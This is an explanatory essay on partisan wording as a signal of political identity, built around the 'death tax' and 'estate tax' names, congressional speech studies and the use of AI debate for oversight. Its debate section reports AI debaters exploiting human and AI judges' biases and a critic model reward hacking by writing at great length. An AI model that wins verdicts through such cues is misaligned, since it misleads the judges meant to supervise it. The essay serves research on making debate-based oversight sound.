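# Partisan Vocabulary and Coded Language as Signals of Political Identity, and Their Possible Use by AI Debaters

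## What a choice of words can tell a listener about the speaker

Partisan vocabulary is the stock of words and phrases that one political party's speakers use markedly more often than the other's. Often the two parties have rival names for the same thing, so a listener who hears the name can guess at the speaker's politics. The best-known American pair is "estate tax" and "death tax". Both refer to the federal tax on the property people leave when they die. One fact about that tax, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Federal Estate Tax*, fits into three sentences that differ only in the name:

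- In 2026 the federal estate tax exempts the first $15 million that a person leaves.
- In 2026 the federal death tax exempts the first $15 million that a person leaves.
- In 2026 the federal tax on the property of people who have died exempts the first $15 million that a person leaves.

The three sentences are true or false together, because all of them can be checked against the same figure in the same statute. The fact they state also matters by itself. Fewer than one estate in a thousand has faced the tax since the 2017 tax law raised the exemption. In *Stories or Science?* (Sides, 2016), support for the tax rose when survey respondents received correct information about who might owe it. The information seemed at least as persuasive as arguments about equality or fairness, and it worked mostly on conservatives and Republicans with lower incomes.

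The name can also change how a reader judges the tax, which is called framing. "Estate tax" sounds like a tax on the rich, while "death tax" sounds like a tax on everyone. *Stylistic Variation and Stancetaking in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Ochsner, 2018) describes a survey by the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Mary Layton Atkinson. People asked about the "estate tax" thought that few American families paid it, while people asked about the "death tax" thought that most did, although neither name contains a claim about how many families pay. Political scientists also use "framing" for larger choices, such as which question a debate is about. *Public Opinion and the Push to Repeal the Estate Tax* (Birney, Graetz and Shapiro, 2006) found that support for repeal looked overwhelming when the issue was fairness, but not when the issue was whether repeal deserved priority.

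Finally, a reader can learn something about the writer. Readers can easily guess the party of a politician who says "death tax", according to Business Insider's *Republicans say 'death tax' while Democrats say 'estate tax'*, which quotes the communication scholar Dietram Scheufele as saying that "every tribe has its own words". Such a signal is about the speaker rather than the tax, so it would work just as well if "death tax" were the more flattering of the two names.

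### Why framing and signaling look alike

Suppose a conservative reads the "death tax" sentence and becomes more hostile to the tax. The phrase may have made the tax sound worse, or it may have shown that the writer is a fellow conservative, whom the reader trusts about taxes. Both explanations predict the same change, so we cannot tell from this reader's reaction which one is right.

Researchers sometimes deliberately merge the attitude a word conveys with the party of the person using it. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, built a model that separates a word's denotation (the thing it refers to) from its connotation (roughly, the attitudes and associations that come with it). The model moved "estate tax" and "death tax" closer together in denotation and further apart in connotation. But in the congressional speeches used to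 train it, the label for connotation was simply the speaker's party. That is a sensible shortcut for making search results less one-sided, which is how Webson and colleagues applied the model. It leaves open whether a word counts as Republican because it makes its object look bad or only because Republicans say it.

Averages from opinion polls have a similar weakness. In 2002 the National Election Studies, an academic survey of American voters, asked respondents about repealing either the "estate tax" or the "death tax", with the name chosen at random. Repeal won 72% support under the first name and 75% under the second, according to Good Authority's *Public Relations and the "Death Tax"* (2008). The three-point gap may mean that the harsher name hardly matters, but the same gap would appear if the name drew Republicans toward repeal and pushed nearly as many Democrats away from it.

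Two comparisons would help show whether "death tax" works as a frame or as an identity signal. The first is between readers of different parties. A frame should push both parties in the same direction, because it makes the tax sound worse to everyone, while a signal should persuade the in-group (people who share the speaker's political side) and put off the out-group (people on the other side). The second is between topics. A frame should affect only readers' views of the tax, so if readers who have seen "death tax" also become readier to believe the same writer about road repairs, they have learned something about the writer. Neither comparison is conclusive, since a Democrat who has heard the phrase for years may be unaffected by the frame and still recognize the signal.

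Speakers sometimes signal their party without framing the issue. Ochsner describes work by Lauren Hall-Lew and colleagues on the 2007 House debate about sending more troops to Iraq, which found that Republicans more often pronounced the second vowel of "Iraq" as in "cat" and Democrats as in "father". Neither pronunciation presents the war more favorably. Donald Trump did nearly the reverse when he promised, in a remark quoted by Business Insider, to end the "crushing, horrible, and unfair estate tax". He attacked the tax with his adjectives while using the Democrats' preferred name for it, although he went on to mention the Republicans' preferred name as well.

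### Announcing a side and letting it show

A speaker can also make an explicit identity claim, such as "As a conservative, I oppose this tax." An opponent can dispute the claim, and a moderator can delete it without losing the argument about the tax. An implicit signal is harder to remove because the speaker has to call the tax something. Some implicit signals are also covert, meaning that members of the speaker's group detect them more often than outsiders do. The usual example is the dog whistle, which has an ordinary meaning for most listeners and a further meaning or effect for some. "Death tax" is hardly covert, since both parties know which side uses it.

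A listener can pick up a political signal that the speaker didn't intend. The modern use of "death tax" began as a deliberate choice. Jim Martin, the founder of a conservative seniors' group, takes credit in The American Prospect's *Meet Mr. Death* for coining the phrase in 1993, although Barry Popik's *Death Tax (estate tax)* traces it in print to at least 1892. Anyone in Martin's office who called the tax by its legal name had to pay a dollar. The Republican pollster Frank Luntz then found that voters resented a "death tax" more than an "estate tax" or an "inheritance tax", and he passed the finding to his party. After some years, newspapers and magazines began to use the phrase in neutral contexts. A reader may therefore wrongly take a reporter for a Republican when the reporter has only picked up the phrase from colleagues.

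The Wall Street Journal faced this problem in 2009, when its style editor told reporters to stop using "death tax" in news stories because opponents of the tax had long used it. Talking Points Memo's *WSJ Style Memo* reports that the editor compared the phrase to "pro-life" and "pro-choice". Buchanan (2009), in *Death and Journalism*, agreed with the ban but not with the reason, because supporters of the tax have long said "estate tax" and the same rule would ban that name too. Buchanan preferred "estate tax" because it is correct. But the article that prompted the memo had referred to "state death taxes", which was also correct. The federal tax code has a section with that heading, the U.S. Code's *State death taxes* (2023), which lets an estate deduct what it has paid to the states. The phrase looked partisan even though it was accurate, so a fact-checker would have had no reason to change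 it.

### Two names for one tax on the House floor

Linguists call alternate words for the same concept a sociolinguistic lexical variable. CH-Wang and Jurgens (2021) use this definition in *Using Sociolinguistic Variables to Reveal Changing Attitudes Towards Sexuality and Gender*, which studies, among others, the words people use for a significant other, such as "partner". People differ in which word they choose, so the choice carries information about them.

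In a small study in an undergraduate research journal, Ochsner treated the two names for the tax as such a variable and counted them in all 25 floor speeches of a House debate on April 16, 2015, about a bill to repeal the tax.

| | "Estate tax" | "Death tax" | Share of "death tax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 27 | 12 | 30.8% |
| Republicans | 4 | 34 | 89.5% |

If a listener knows these rates and starts with even odds on the speaker's party, then after one "death tax" the probability that the speaker is a Republican is 0.895 / (0.895 + 0.308), or about 74%. After one "estate tax", the probability that the speaker is a Democrat is 0.692 / (0.692 + 0.105), or about 87%. The statutory term, "estate tax", was therefore the stronger clue in that debate. But it leaned Republican from the 1970s until about 2000 in a far larger count of congressional speech, which Chicago Booth's *How to Talk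 Like a Democrat (or a Republican)* charts.

These are 77 utterances from a single afternoon's argument, and a few speakers supplied many of them. Ochsner's significance test (p < 0.0001) treats each utterance as independent and so makes the result look more certain than it is. The count is also blind to what a speaker does with a word. Mike Thompson, a California Democrat, accounts for four of his party's twelve uses of "death tax", and all four are attacks on the phrase. Thompson called it "partisan jargon" and told listeners that anyone who says it is talking about politics and not about policy. (Thompson also said that the words appear nowhere in the tax code, which the section on state death taxes shows to be false.)

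Six more of the twelve came from Sanford Bishop, a Georgia Democrat who co-sponsored the repeal. Bishop opened with "death tax" and called it "downright un-American", then changed to "estate tax" when comparing the American rate with other countries' and when reporting what the other side thought. Ochsner reads the switching as a moderate's way of placing himself between the parties. A simpler reading is that Bishop used the loaded term for the attack and the official term for the figures. Eleven utterances are too few to show which reading is right.

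Bishop was also the only Democrat in the debate who opposed the tax. The other nine defended it, and every Republican who spoke opposed it. Because party and position matched so closely, the debate provides very little evidence about whether "death tax" marks a Republican or merely an opponent of the tax. The difference matters because listeners who already know a speaker's position on the bill learn something from the term only if it marks the speaker as a member of their own party.

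### A judge who has to pick a winner

In AI debate, too, the judge knows from the start which answer each speaker is defending. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to answer unaided. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each model for winning. In one example, the models debate where the judge should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the point on which the models still disagree, not everything about Alaska and Bali. The method depends on the claim that "it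 is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the winning strategy for both models is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and a person can supervise models that are far more knowledgeable.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem. If an algorithm that runs in reasonable time replaces the human judge, and the debaters play perfectly, the algorithm can settle any question in PSPACE. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the class of questions whose answers such an algorithm could check alone. But human judges, unlike the algorithm, make mistakes. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion.

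Results with human judges are fairly encouraging so far. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not improve accuracy. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and found that their accuracy on factual claims about the disease rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Some proposed uses are more political. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) includes the example of two models debating which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial.

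Training rewards an AI debater for winning the verdict, however it wins, so cues unrelated to the argument are a problem. If some turn of phrase wins slightly more often, training will make it more common, even if no one intended that. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far presentation can move a verdict. They had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a technique that exploits a bias in human judgment, such as needless jargon or extra length. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used the technique (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That side accused an innocent suspect in half of the manipulated debates, so the advantage was unrelated to the truth. The figure probably overstates the effect somewhat, since Liu and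 colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge. None of the techniques concerned the debater's identity.

Models can find such weaknesses without help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with an AI judge, reports that in preliminary experiments the critic model soon dominated by writing at great length, which the judge favored. The paper argues that, with current models and rules, debaters will by default learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

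Refutation, the opponent's usual response, is also nearly useless against a partisan phrase. A name for a tax is not a claim that can be refuted, and the sentence around it may be true, as the one about the $15 million is. The opponent could copy Thompson and spend part of a short turn warning the judge about partisan jargon, but with a Republican judge, that might only make it clearer which debater sounds like a Republican.

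Most of the evidence on partisan wording comes from American politics and human speakers, so it applies only indirectly to AI debaters. If a debater never states a political identity, could its wording still lead a judge to think they are on the same side, and would that change the verdict?

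## Counting partisan phrases in large bodies of text

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, measured how differently Republicans and Democrats spoke in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016. They asked how confidently an observer could identify a speaker's party after hearing a single phrase.

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) counted phrases in the Congressional Record, a nearly verbatim account of what members say on the floor. They deleted very common words, cut the rest down to their stems and counted each pair of neighboring words, so that "war in Iraq" became "war iraq". They also removed procedural language, because a party's use of it may depend on whether the party holds the majority. To identify this language, they started with the wording of two manuals of parliamentary rules and added phrases that often appear in the same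 speeches (*Supplement to Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*). After they also dropped the rarest phrases, 508,352 different phrases remained, which 7,732 speakers had used 287 million times.

### From counts to a probability

The model treats a speech as a series of independent draws from this vocabulary. In each two-year session of Congress, every phrase has a score for every speaker:

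score = α + x·γ + φ (φ only if the speaker is a Republican)

Here α is the phrase's general popularity in that session, x·γ is the effect of the speaker's state, region, gender, chamber and majority status, and φ is the effect of party. The probability that the speaker's next phrase is this one equals e raised to the power of the score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all phrases. Apart from a rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to one, φ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which Republicans use the phrase divided by the rate at which Democrats use it.

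Gentzkow and colleagues adjust for region because few people would call a regional habit of speech a party difference. But a listener trying to guess a speaker's party can still use a Southern expression as a clue if Republicans are more likely to use it. The estimates are higher without the adjustments, so the main results probably understate how much a listener can infer from wording.

Now write qR for the probability that a Republican's next phrase is a given one, and qD for the same probability among Democrats. An observer who starts with even odds and hears the phrase should believe that the speaker is a Republican with probability

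ρ = qR / (qR + qD)

This is the calculation that gave 74% for "death tax" in the 2015 House debate. The partisanship of speech is the average probability that such an observer gives to the speaker's true party:

π = ½ Σ qR ρ + ½ Σ qD (1 − ρ)

Both sums run over the whole vocabulary. If the parties spoke identically, every ρ would be ½ and so would π. If they had no phrase in common, π would be 1.

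Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, counted the two names for the tax in the 2005 Congressional Record. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. If these names were the entire vocabulary, Republicans would choose "death tax" 88.8% of the time and Democrats 15.2%, so ρ would be 0.85 for "death tax" and 0.12 for "estate tax". For a Republican speaker, the average probability the observer assigns to the right party would be 0.888 × 0.85 + 0.112 × 0.12, or about 0.77. The average is the same for a Democrat, so π is 0.77. An observer who always named the likelier party would be right about 87% of the time, which is higher than π because π averages the observer's confidence in the right party instead of counting correct guesses.

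Most phrases are far less telling. The table gives some of the most partisan ones from two sessions, with the rates that Gentzkow and colleagues estimate per 100,000 phrases and the ρ that follows from them. (The endings that stemming removed are back in place.)

| Session | Phrase | Republicans | Democrats | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | "illegal immigration" | 34 | 7 | 0.83 |
| 2007–08 | "tax increase" | 87 | 20 | 0.81 |
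| 2007–08 | "American people" | 230 | 278 | 0.45 |
| 2007–08 | "war in Iraq" | 18 | 78 | 0.19 |
| 2015–16 | "religious freedom" | 34 | 4 | 0.89 |
| 2015–16 | "American people" | 327 | 205 | 0.61 |
| 2015–16 | "climate change" | 23 | 94 | 0.20 |
| 2015–16 | "gun violence" | 3 | 74 | 0.04 |

"American people" ranks high because it is very common, even though a single use barely changes the odds that a speaker belongs to one party or the other. The ranking scores a phrase by how much less an observer could tell about a speaker's party if the phrase were removed from the vocabulary. "American people" also switched parties between the two sessions. Gentzkow and colleagues list the ten most partisan phrases for every tenth session and for the most recent one. The phrase is on four of those lists, each time for the party that did not hold the presidency, so it may be more a sign of being in opposition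 than of belonging to either party.

The most Democratic phrase of 2007–08 was "dog coalition", with 90 uses per 100,000 among Democrats and none among Republicans. It comes from the Blue Dog Coalition, a group of moderate Democrats, so a member who says "the Blue Dog Coalition believes" is close to making an explicit identity claim.

### How weak phrases add up

A speaker can reveal their party through one strongly partisan phrase or several mildly partisan ones. In an invented example, one party uses a strong phrase 30 times per 100,000 and the other uses it 2 times, so the likelihood ratio is 15 and ρ is 30 / 32, or 0.94. The first party also uses each of five mild phrases 1.5 times as often as the second. Hearing one mild phrase raises an observer's probability that the speaker belongs to the first party from 50% to only 60%. If the phrases are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply,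 so hearing all five gives a ratio of 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6, and a probability of 7.6 / 8.6, or about 0.88. Seven such phrases would be roughly as informative as the strong one.

Researchers often work with log odds because addition is easier to follow than multiplication. Each mild phrase adds the same amount to the log odds, and a phrase that leans the other way subtracts that amount. If one of the five phrases leaned toward the second party, it would cancel one of the other four, leaving three and a probability of 0.77.

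The 0.88 figure assumes that the five mild phrases occur independently. Phrases often occur together, because speakers repeat a stock line or take several expressions from one memo. If the five phrases always appear together, the other four add no information after the first, and the probability stays at 0.60. Gentzkow and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for this. Real text lies somewhere between the two cases, so 0.88 is too high for five phrases from the same talking points.

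Strong phrases are also rare in ordinary speech. After the filtering, a minute of congressional speech contains about 33 phrases, so one that a party uses 30 times per 100,000 phrases comes up about once in 100 minutes. That rate is an average over every subject Congress discusses. Phrases that name the estate tax come up more often in a debate about it, because speakers have to name the tax every few sentences.

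### Why simple counts exaggerate

Nobody knows the true qR and qD. Counting each party's uses of a phrase and putting the observed shares into the formula badly exaggerates the difference between the parties, because most phrases are rare and the uses of a rare phrase can all come from one party by chance. In another example with invented numbers, 200,000 phrases each occur five times in a session, and both parties talk equally much and in exactly the same way. For any one phrase, the chance that all five uses come from the same party is 2 × (½)⁵, or 1 in 16, so about 12,500 phrases would look perfectly partisan by chance.

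When a Republican happens to use a rare phrase, this raises both the estimated rate at which Republicans use it and the estimated probability that someone who uses it is a Republican. The formula multiplies these two estimates, so the errors reinforce each other.

The exaggeration is worse where there is less text per phrase, so it distorts comparisons over time. By the counts that Gentzkow and colleagues give for each session, members used the average phrase about 5 times in 1873–75 and about 16 times in 2007–09. Simple counting therefore makes the nineteenth century look much more partisan than it was and the recent rise look small. Jensen and colleagues concluded from an index they published in 2012 that polarization was as high or higher in earlier years. Gentzkow and colleagues think the same problem could have produced this result.

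One of their two remedies is to score each speaker using values of ρ estimated for every phrase from all the other members' speech. They average those values over the phrases the speaker used, so chance patterns in the speaker's own words can't affect the probabilities used to score them. This method is simple, but it can't adjust for region or other characteristics, and it doesn't produce a list of partisan phrases.

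Their preferred remedy is to penalize party effects. The fitting procedure chooses the values of α, γ and φ that best explain the counts, subject to a penalty of λ|φ| for every party effect that differs from zero. For a phrase with five uses, all Republican, a nonzero φ rarely improves the fit by more than the penalty, so φ stays at zero and ρ stays near ½. For "death tax," the improvement easily exceeds the penalty. A standard statistical criterion, which weighs fit against the number of effects in the model, sets λ for each phrase.

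To check the remedies, Gentzkow and colleagues randomly reassigned parties to speakers and repeated the analysis. A sound estimate from the shuffled data should be ½, because the party labels are meaningless. Simple counting gave estimates far above ½ that rose and fell over the years much as they had in the real data, so most of what it had seemed to measure was noise. Both remedies gave estimates close to ½. The researchers also learned the phrases from four-fifths of the speakers and tested them on the remaining fifth. Predictions from simple counting were much less accurate than its estimates had implied, while those from the other two methods were about as accurate as implied.

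Small collections of text are especially prone to this error. *Analyzing Polarization in Social Media* (2019) ranks the most partisan words in tweets about 21 mass shootings by their log odds, each divided by its margin of error. Analysts usually want a score of about 2, positive or negative, before they rule out chance. In the lists for a shooting in Fresno, California, every score is smaller than 0.7. On one subtopic, the Republican and Democratic lists consist of the same two words, "victim" and "kill". Anyone who measured partisan wording in a few dozen AI debates would have the same problem.

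### A sharp rise in the 1990s

With the bias under control, the estimate for 1873–75 is that an observer who heard one minute of a member's speech would on average have assigned a 54% probability to the member's actual party. That figure rose slowly to 57% by 1989–90, then to 73% by 2007–09. Gentzkow and colleagues describe these figures as chances of guessing correctly, but an observer who always picked the likelier party would be right somewhat more often, as in the example of the two tax names.

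Gentzkow and colleagues sorted phrases into 22 topics, such as taxes, crime and immigration, to test whether the parties had started to talk about different things or to use different words for the same things. They compared how much an observer would learn about a speaker's party from the topic alone and from the choice of phrase within a topic. The choice of phrase carried much more information and accounted for most of the rise in partisanship. The increases were largest for immigration, crime and religion.

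The result fits the idea that speakers signal their party through rival names for the same thing, but it supports the idea less strongly than it may seem to, because the topics are broad. On energy in 2007–08, Republicans talked about the "outer continental shelf" and Democrats about "oil companies". Unlike "death tax" and "estate tax", which name the same thing, these phrases refer to different aspects of a subject, and a speaker who switched from one to the other would be making a different argument. True synonyms must therefore account for less of the rise than wording within topics does as a whole, and nobody has separated the two on this scale.

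Gentzkow and colleagues trace the rise to innovation in political persuasion. The turning point came around the 1994 election, when Republicans under Newt Gingrich won the House for the first time in forty years on a platform called the Contract with America. The pollster Frank Luntz, who later tested "death tax" on voters, helped write it. Luntz had focus groups turn dials as they listened so he could see which words worked. Phrases from the Contract became much more partisan in the next Congress and kept getting more so, even as members used them less. Democrats tried to copy the method. Most of the rise comes from a small minority of phrases, which is also consistent with parties coaching their members. Gentzkow and Shapiro quote a Republican staffer who described "training members to say 'death tax'".

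This evidence rests mostly on timing, and the researchers don't claim to have settled the cause. Both parties had set up offices to coordinate their language before 1994. Television may also have contributed. The cable network C-SPAN had broadcast House speeches live since 1979 and Senate speeches since 1986. Those dates are too early for C-SPAN to have set off the change, but recording speeches increased both the benefit of a good phrase and the damage from a careless one.

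Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022), in *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, tested the result on 614,613 Senate speeches from 1981 to 2017, using a model that was not given the senators' parties. The model sorts phrases into 25 topics and places each senator on a line. A senator at zero uses a topic's phrases in neutral proportions, and one further out favors some and avoids others. The researchers looked up the senators' parties only afterwards. They found that the gap between the parties was almost zero before the 1990s, rose rapidly to a peak around 2010, and then declined slightly. Hofmarcher, Vavra and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, present the work as a replication.

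The agreement is reassuring because the two methods are very different, although both use the same record of speeches. The re-analysis is less helpful for identifying the cause. The typical Republican and the typical Democrat had moved apart by the Congress of 1991–93, before the 1994 Contract with America, but the bulk of the two parties overlapped until 1997. A gradual change that began before 1994 would fit these dates at least as well as a sudden one.

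### Party or position?

The 2015 House debate does not show whether the two names marked a party or a position on the tax. Voting records over a longer period help to separate these possibilities. If partisan wording only followed what members believe, the parties' language should have diverged when their voting did. But Gentzkow and colleagues note that voting was about as divided in the late nineteenth century as it is now, and that the present increase in divided voting began around 1950, some forty years before the change in wording.

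The same pattern holds for individual members. Those who vote more conservatively also sound more Republican, with a correlation of 0.54. Among members of the same party, the correlation falls to 0.13. So readers can learn a good deal about a member's party from the member's phrases, but rather little about how far left or right the member stands within it. Part of the drop is due to noise, because many members speak little. Among those who speak more, the correlation within a party is 0.21, which is still low.

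Hofmarcher and colleagues find similar mismatches. Byron Dorgan ranked as the most liberal Democratic senator by wording in the later sessions they studied, though his votes put him in the middle of his party. Gordon Smith, who had a reputation as a moderate, ranked as the second most conservative Republican by wording. These findings favor the view that partisan phrases mark party membership and not just opinions. They don't establish this for any one phrase, and a member's overall voting record isn't the same as their view on a single issue such as the estate tax.

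### Scoring newspapers against Congress

Nine years before the study of Congress, Gentzkow and Shapiro used partisan phrases to measure the slant of 433 American daily newspapers. From the 2005 Congressional Record, they picked 1,000 phrases of two or three words that one party used much more than the other. They chose them with a chi-squared statistic, which takes into account how much evidence there is for each phrase. A plain likelihood ratio would have been a poor guide, since it is infinite for any phrase that one Republican said once and no Democrat said.

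Next they measured how the use of each phrase changes with a member's politics. As a stand-in for those politics they took George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's district or state. For each phrase p they fitted a line, f = a + b·y, where f is the phrase's share of a member's partisan phrases and y is the Bush vote. They then ran the calculation backwards for each newspaper and looked for the value of y that best fits its own phrase shares:

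ŷ = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

The measure estimates how Republican a district would be if its representative talked like the newspaper, but it doesn't show what unbiased reporting would sound like. As one would expect, The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the ratio was only 1.3 in the more conservative Washington Times.

The index is noisy, even among members of Congress, whose politics are known. Its correlation with the Bush vote there is 0.61. The square of that is 0.37, so about 63% of the variation is noise, and Gentzkow and Shapiro use the same share as a benchmark for newspapers. The index's correlation with readers' own ratings of newspapers is 0.40, even though the average newspaper used these phrases more than 13,000 times in the year. A debate transcript might contain five or ten of them, which is far too few to place its author on a scale from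 left to right, although one strong phrase may be enough to make a good guess at the party.

Phrases can also lose their political meaning outside Congress. Gentzkow and Shapiro dropped the Chicago Defender, a Black newspaper, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of that came from one phrase, "African American", which is a strong sign of a liberal in Congress. In the Defender it mostly described the paper's readers and their city. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022), which applies congressional phrases to local newspapers, lists "deliver babies" among the most Republican phrases of 2005–2008. This is probably because Republicans were arguing for limits on malpractice suits, since "medical liability" is on the same list. In a local newspaper, the phrase is usually about childbirth rather than malpractice law.

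The same problem would arise in AI debates. A list of phrases from Congress would mark a debater as Republican for discussing obstetrics. Detecting partisan signals in a debate would require phrase frequencies from text on the same question, written by people whose party is known.

### After 2016 and outside the United States

The series for Congress stops in 2016, and no later study directly extends it. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025) comes closest. It places about 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 email newsletters by members of Congress from 2009 to 2022 on a scale from left to right, and finds that members' rhetoric became more partisan. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the slight decline that Hofmarcher and colleagues found in the Senate after about 2010, because members choose their own subjects in tweets but speak on the floor about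 the business before the chamber.

Studies that include other countries use different methods. Lauderdale and Herzog (2014) compare speeches in the Irish parliament and the US Senate only with other speeches from the same debate, which holds the topic constant. This is closer to a debate between two AIs than a count over all subjects is. Gentzkow and colleagues report that Lauderdale and Herzog found party differences in the Senate grew faster in speech than in votes between 1995 and 2014. For the British House of Commons, Peterson and Spirling measured how accurately machine-learning programs could tell the parties apart. Gentzkow and colleagues object that this measure shows partisanship even in fictitious data where party has no effect on speech, which is the error that random reassignment is meant to expose.

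*Unveiling Affective Polarization Trends in Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) studies emotional style, not particular phrases, in Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Polarization rose over time, and the government and the opposition differed in style. None of these studies gives a figure comparable to the 73% for Congress. The American result may depend heavily on the two-party system, where half of all speakers belong to each side and a single phrase can separate them. With six parties, a listener might learn from a phrase only that the speaker isn't in the government.

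### The observer who knows every frequency

The formula assumes an ideal observer who knows how often each party uses each of half a million phrases in the current session, starts with even odds and updates perfectly. The 73% therefore estimates how much information the words contain, and a person may extract much less of it. By 2015, someone who last followed politics in 2008 would associate "American people" with the wrong party. But people also hear the small words and the context that the count leaves out.

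A count also cannot show whether a speaker chose a phrase to be recognized, or whether a listener who recognized it would trust the speaker more. Members of Congress are professionals with coaches, and ordinary Republicans and Democrats may talk more alike than their representatives do. If so, the congressional rates would be a poor guide to what a voter expects from a fellow Republican.

The gap between the ideal observer and a real one should be widest for mild phrases. Many Americans have heard that Republicans say "death tax", but hardly anyone could know that one party uses some dull phrase 1.5 times as often as the other. In the invented example, the ideal observer reached 88% confidence after five mild phrases. A listener who had noticed the party difference in only two of them would reach 69%, and one who had noticed none would stay at 50%.

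## Can people guess a speaker's party from single words?

Sloman, Oppenheimer and DeDeo (2021), in *Can we detect conditioned variation in political speech?*, tested whether ordinary Americans have some sense of how each party talks. In four experiments, people saw words without context and judged whether they were more likely to come from a Republican or a Democrat.

A word can suggest a party because it brings to mind a subject people connect with that party, or because the party prefers it to a synonym. In the House, Democrats used "financial" more often than Republicans did, while Republicans used "monetary" more often. Both words concern money, so a listener who thinks of money as a Republican subject would guess "Republican" for both. Only a listener who had picked up the pattern of use could tell which word suggests which party. When listeners already know the subject, only the pattern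 of use gives them more evidence about the speaker's party.

### Finding words that lean toward a party

The researchers counted words in House proceedings from 2012 to 2017. Removing common prepositions, the names of sitting members and other unhelpful words left about 13.5 million uses of 16,218 different words. They scored each word by its log odds, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and classified words scoring above zero as Republican and those below zero as Democratic. To avoid dividing by zero, they added one imaginary use of each word to each party's count.

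This method assigns every word to a party, even if the difference between the parties' usage is tiny or due to chance. Sloman and colleagues therefore compared the labels, which came from the House record, with transcripts of the 2012 and 2016 presidential debates. Of the 2,408 words in both sources, 59% leaned toward the same party, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement was higher for strongly partisan words. But someone who had learned how the parties talk from televised debates could make a sensible guess about a mildly partisan word and still be marked wrong.

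### Accuracy falls when meaning is held constant

The participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the table, an answer is right if it favors the party that used the word more. Someone who knew how often each party used each word would score 100%, even on words the parties used almost equally often, and someone who guessed at random would score 50% on average.

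| Study | Participants | What they judged | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | 75 common, strongly partisan words | 58.6% |
| 2 | 96 | 87 pairs of words that a program rated as similar | 52.0% |
| 3a | 174 | Single words from 25 hand-picked pairs of synonyms | about 53% |
| 3b | 170 | Lists of five of those synonyms | 57.2% |

In Study 1, 127 of 147 participants did better than chance, but the average answers were close to neutral. On a scale from 1 (almost certainly a Democrat) to 6 (almost certainly a Republican), with a midpoint of 3.5, Republican words averaged 3.81 and Democratic words 3.30. The study did not hold meaning constant, so participants could also have guessed from a word's subject.

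For Study 2, the researchers used word2vec, a program that treats words as similar if they appear in similar contexts, to pair Republican words with Democratic ones. Half the participants picked the word in each pair that a Republican was more likely to say, and the other half picked the word that a Democrat was more likely to say. Participants did best on "illegal/undocumented", "man/woman", "father/mother", "freedom/democracy" and "aliens/immigrants", where the Republican word comes first. Some of these pairs are well-known rival names for the same thing, as "death tax" and "estate tax" are. Others, such as "man/woman", differ in meaning, so correct guesses on them are little evidence that people notice patterns of use.

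The program also paired many opposites, such as "morning" and "evening", because opposites appear in similar contexts. Across all the pairs, accuracy was not reliably above chance (p = 0.15) when the analysis allowed for differences between people and between word pairs. It was above chance in an analysis that averaged each person's answers. This group may therefore have had a slight ability to judge these 87 pairs, but the result doesn't support a claim about word pairs in general.

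Study 3a used a stricter list. The researchers started with the 1,421 words that leaned toward the same party in the House and in the presidential debates, then looked for synonyms that leaned toward the other party in both. They kept only the 25 pairs whose words were interchangeable in most sentences, such as "kinds" (Democratic) and "types" (Republican), or "discussion" (Democratic) and "conversation" (Republican). Each participant saw one word from each pair, so nobody could compare the two.

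In 18 of the 25 pairs, the average answers differed in the right direction, but only eight of those differences were statistically significant. In three other pairs, people were wrong by a statistically significant margin. For example, they thought "principles" sounded more Democratic than "values", when the reverse was true. One of the eight successes was "barriers/walls", which the researchers tested in 2018, after Donald Trump had campaigned on the slogan "build the wall". Participants may have remembered that slogan rather than noticed how often each party says "walls".

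One party used the average word in Study 3a only about 1.3 times as often as the other did, so even a listener who knew exactly how often each party used it would guess the speaker's party correctly just 57% of the time. A listener who correctly picks which party uses a word more for 53% of such words would guess a real speaker's party correctly about 50.4% of the time (0.53 × 0.57 + 0.47 × 0.43), barely better than chance.

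### Why five words did better than one

In Study 3b, participants imagined overhearing a list of five words that all leaned toward the same party. Accuracy was about four percentage points higher than with single words, which might suggest that people are sensitive to the combined pattern.

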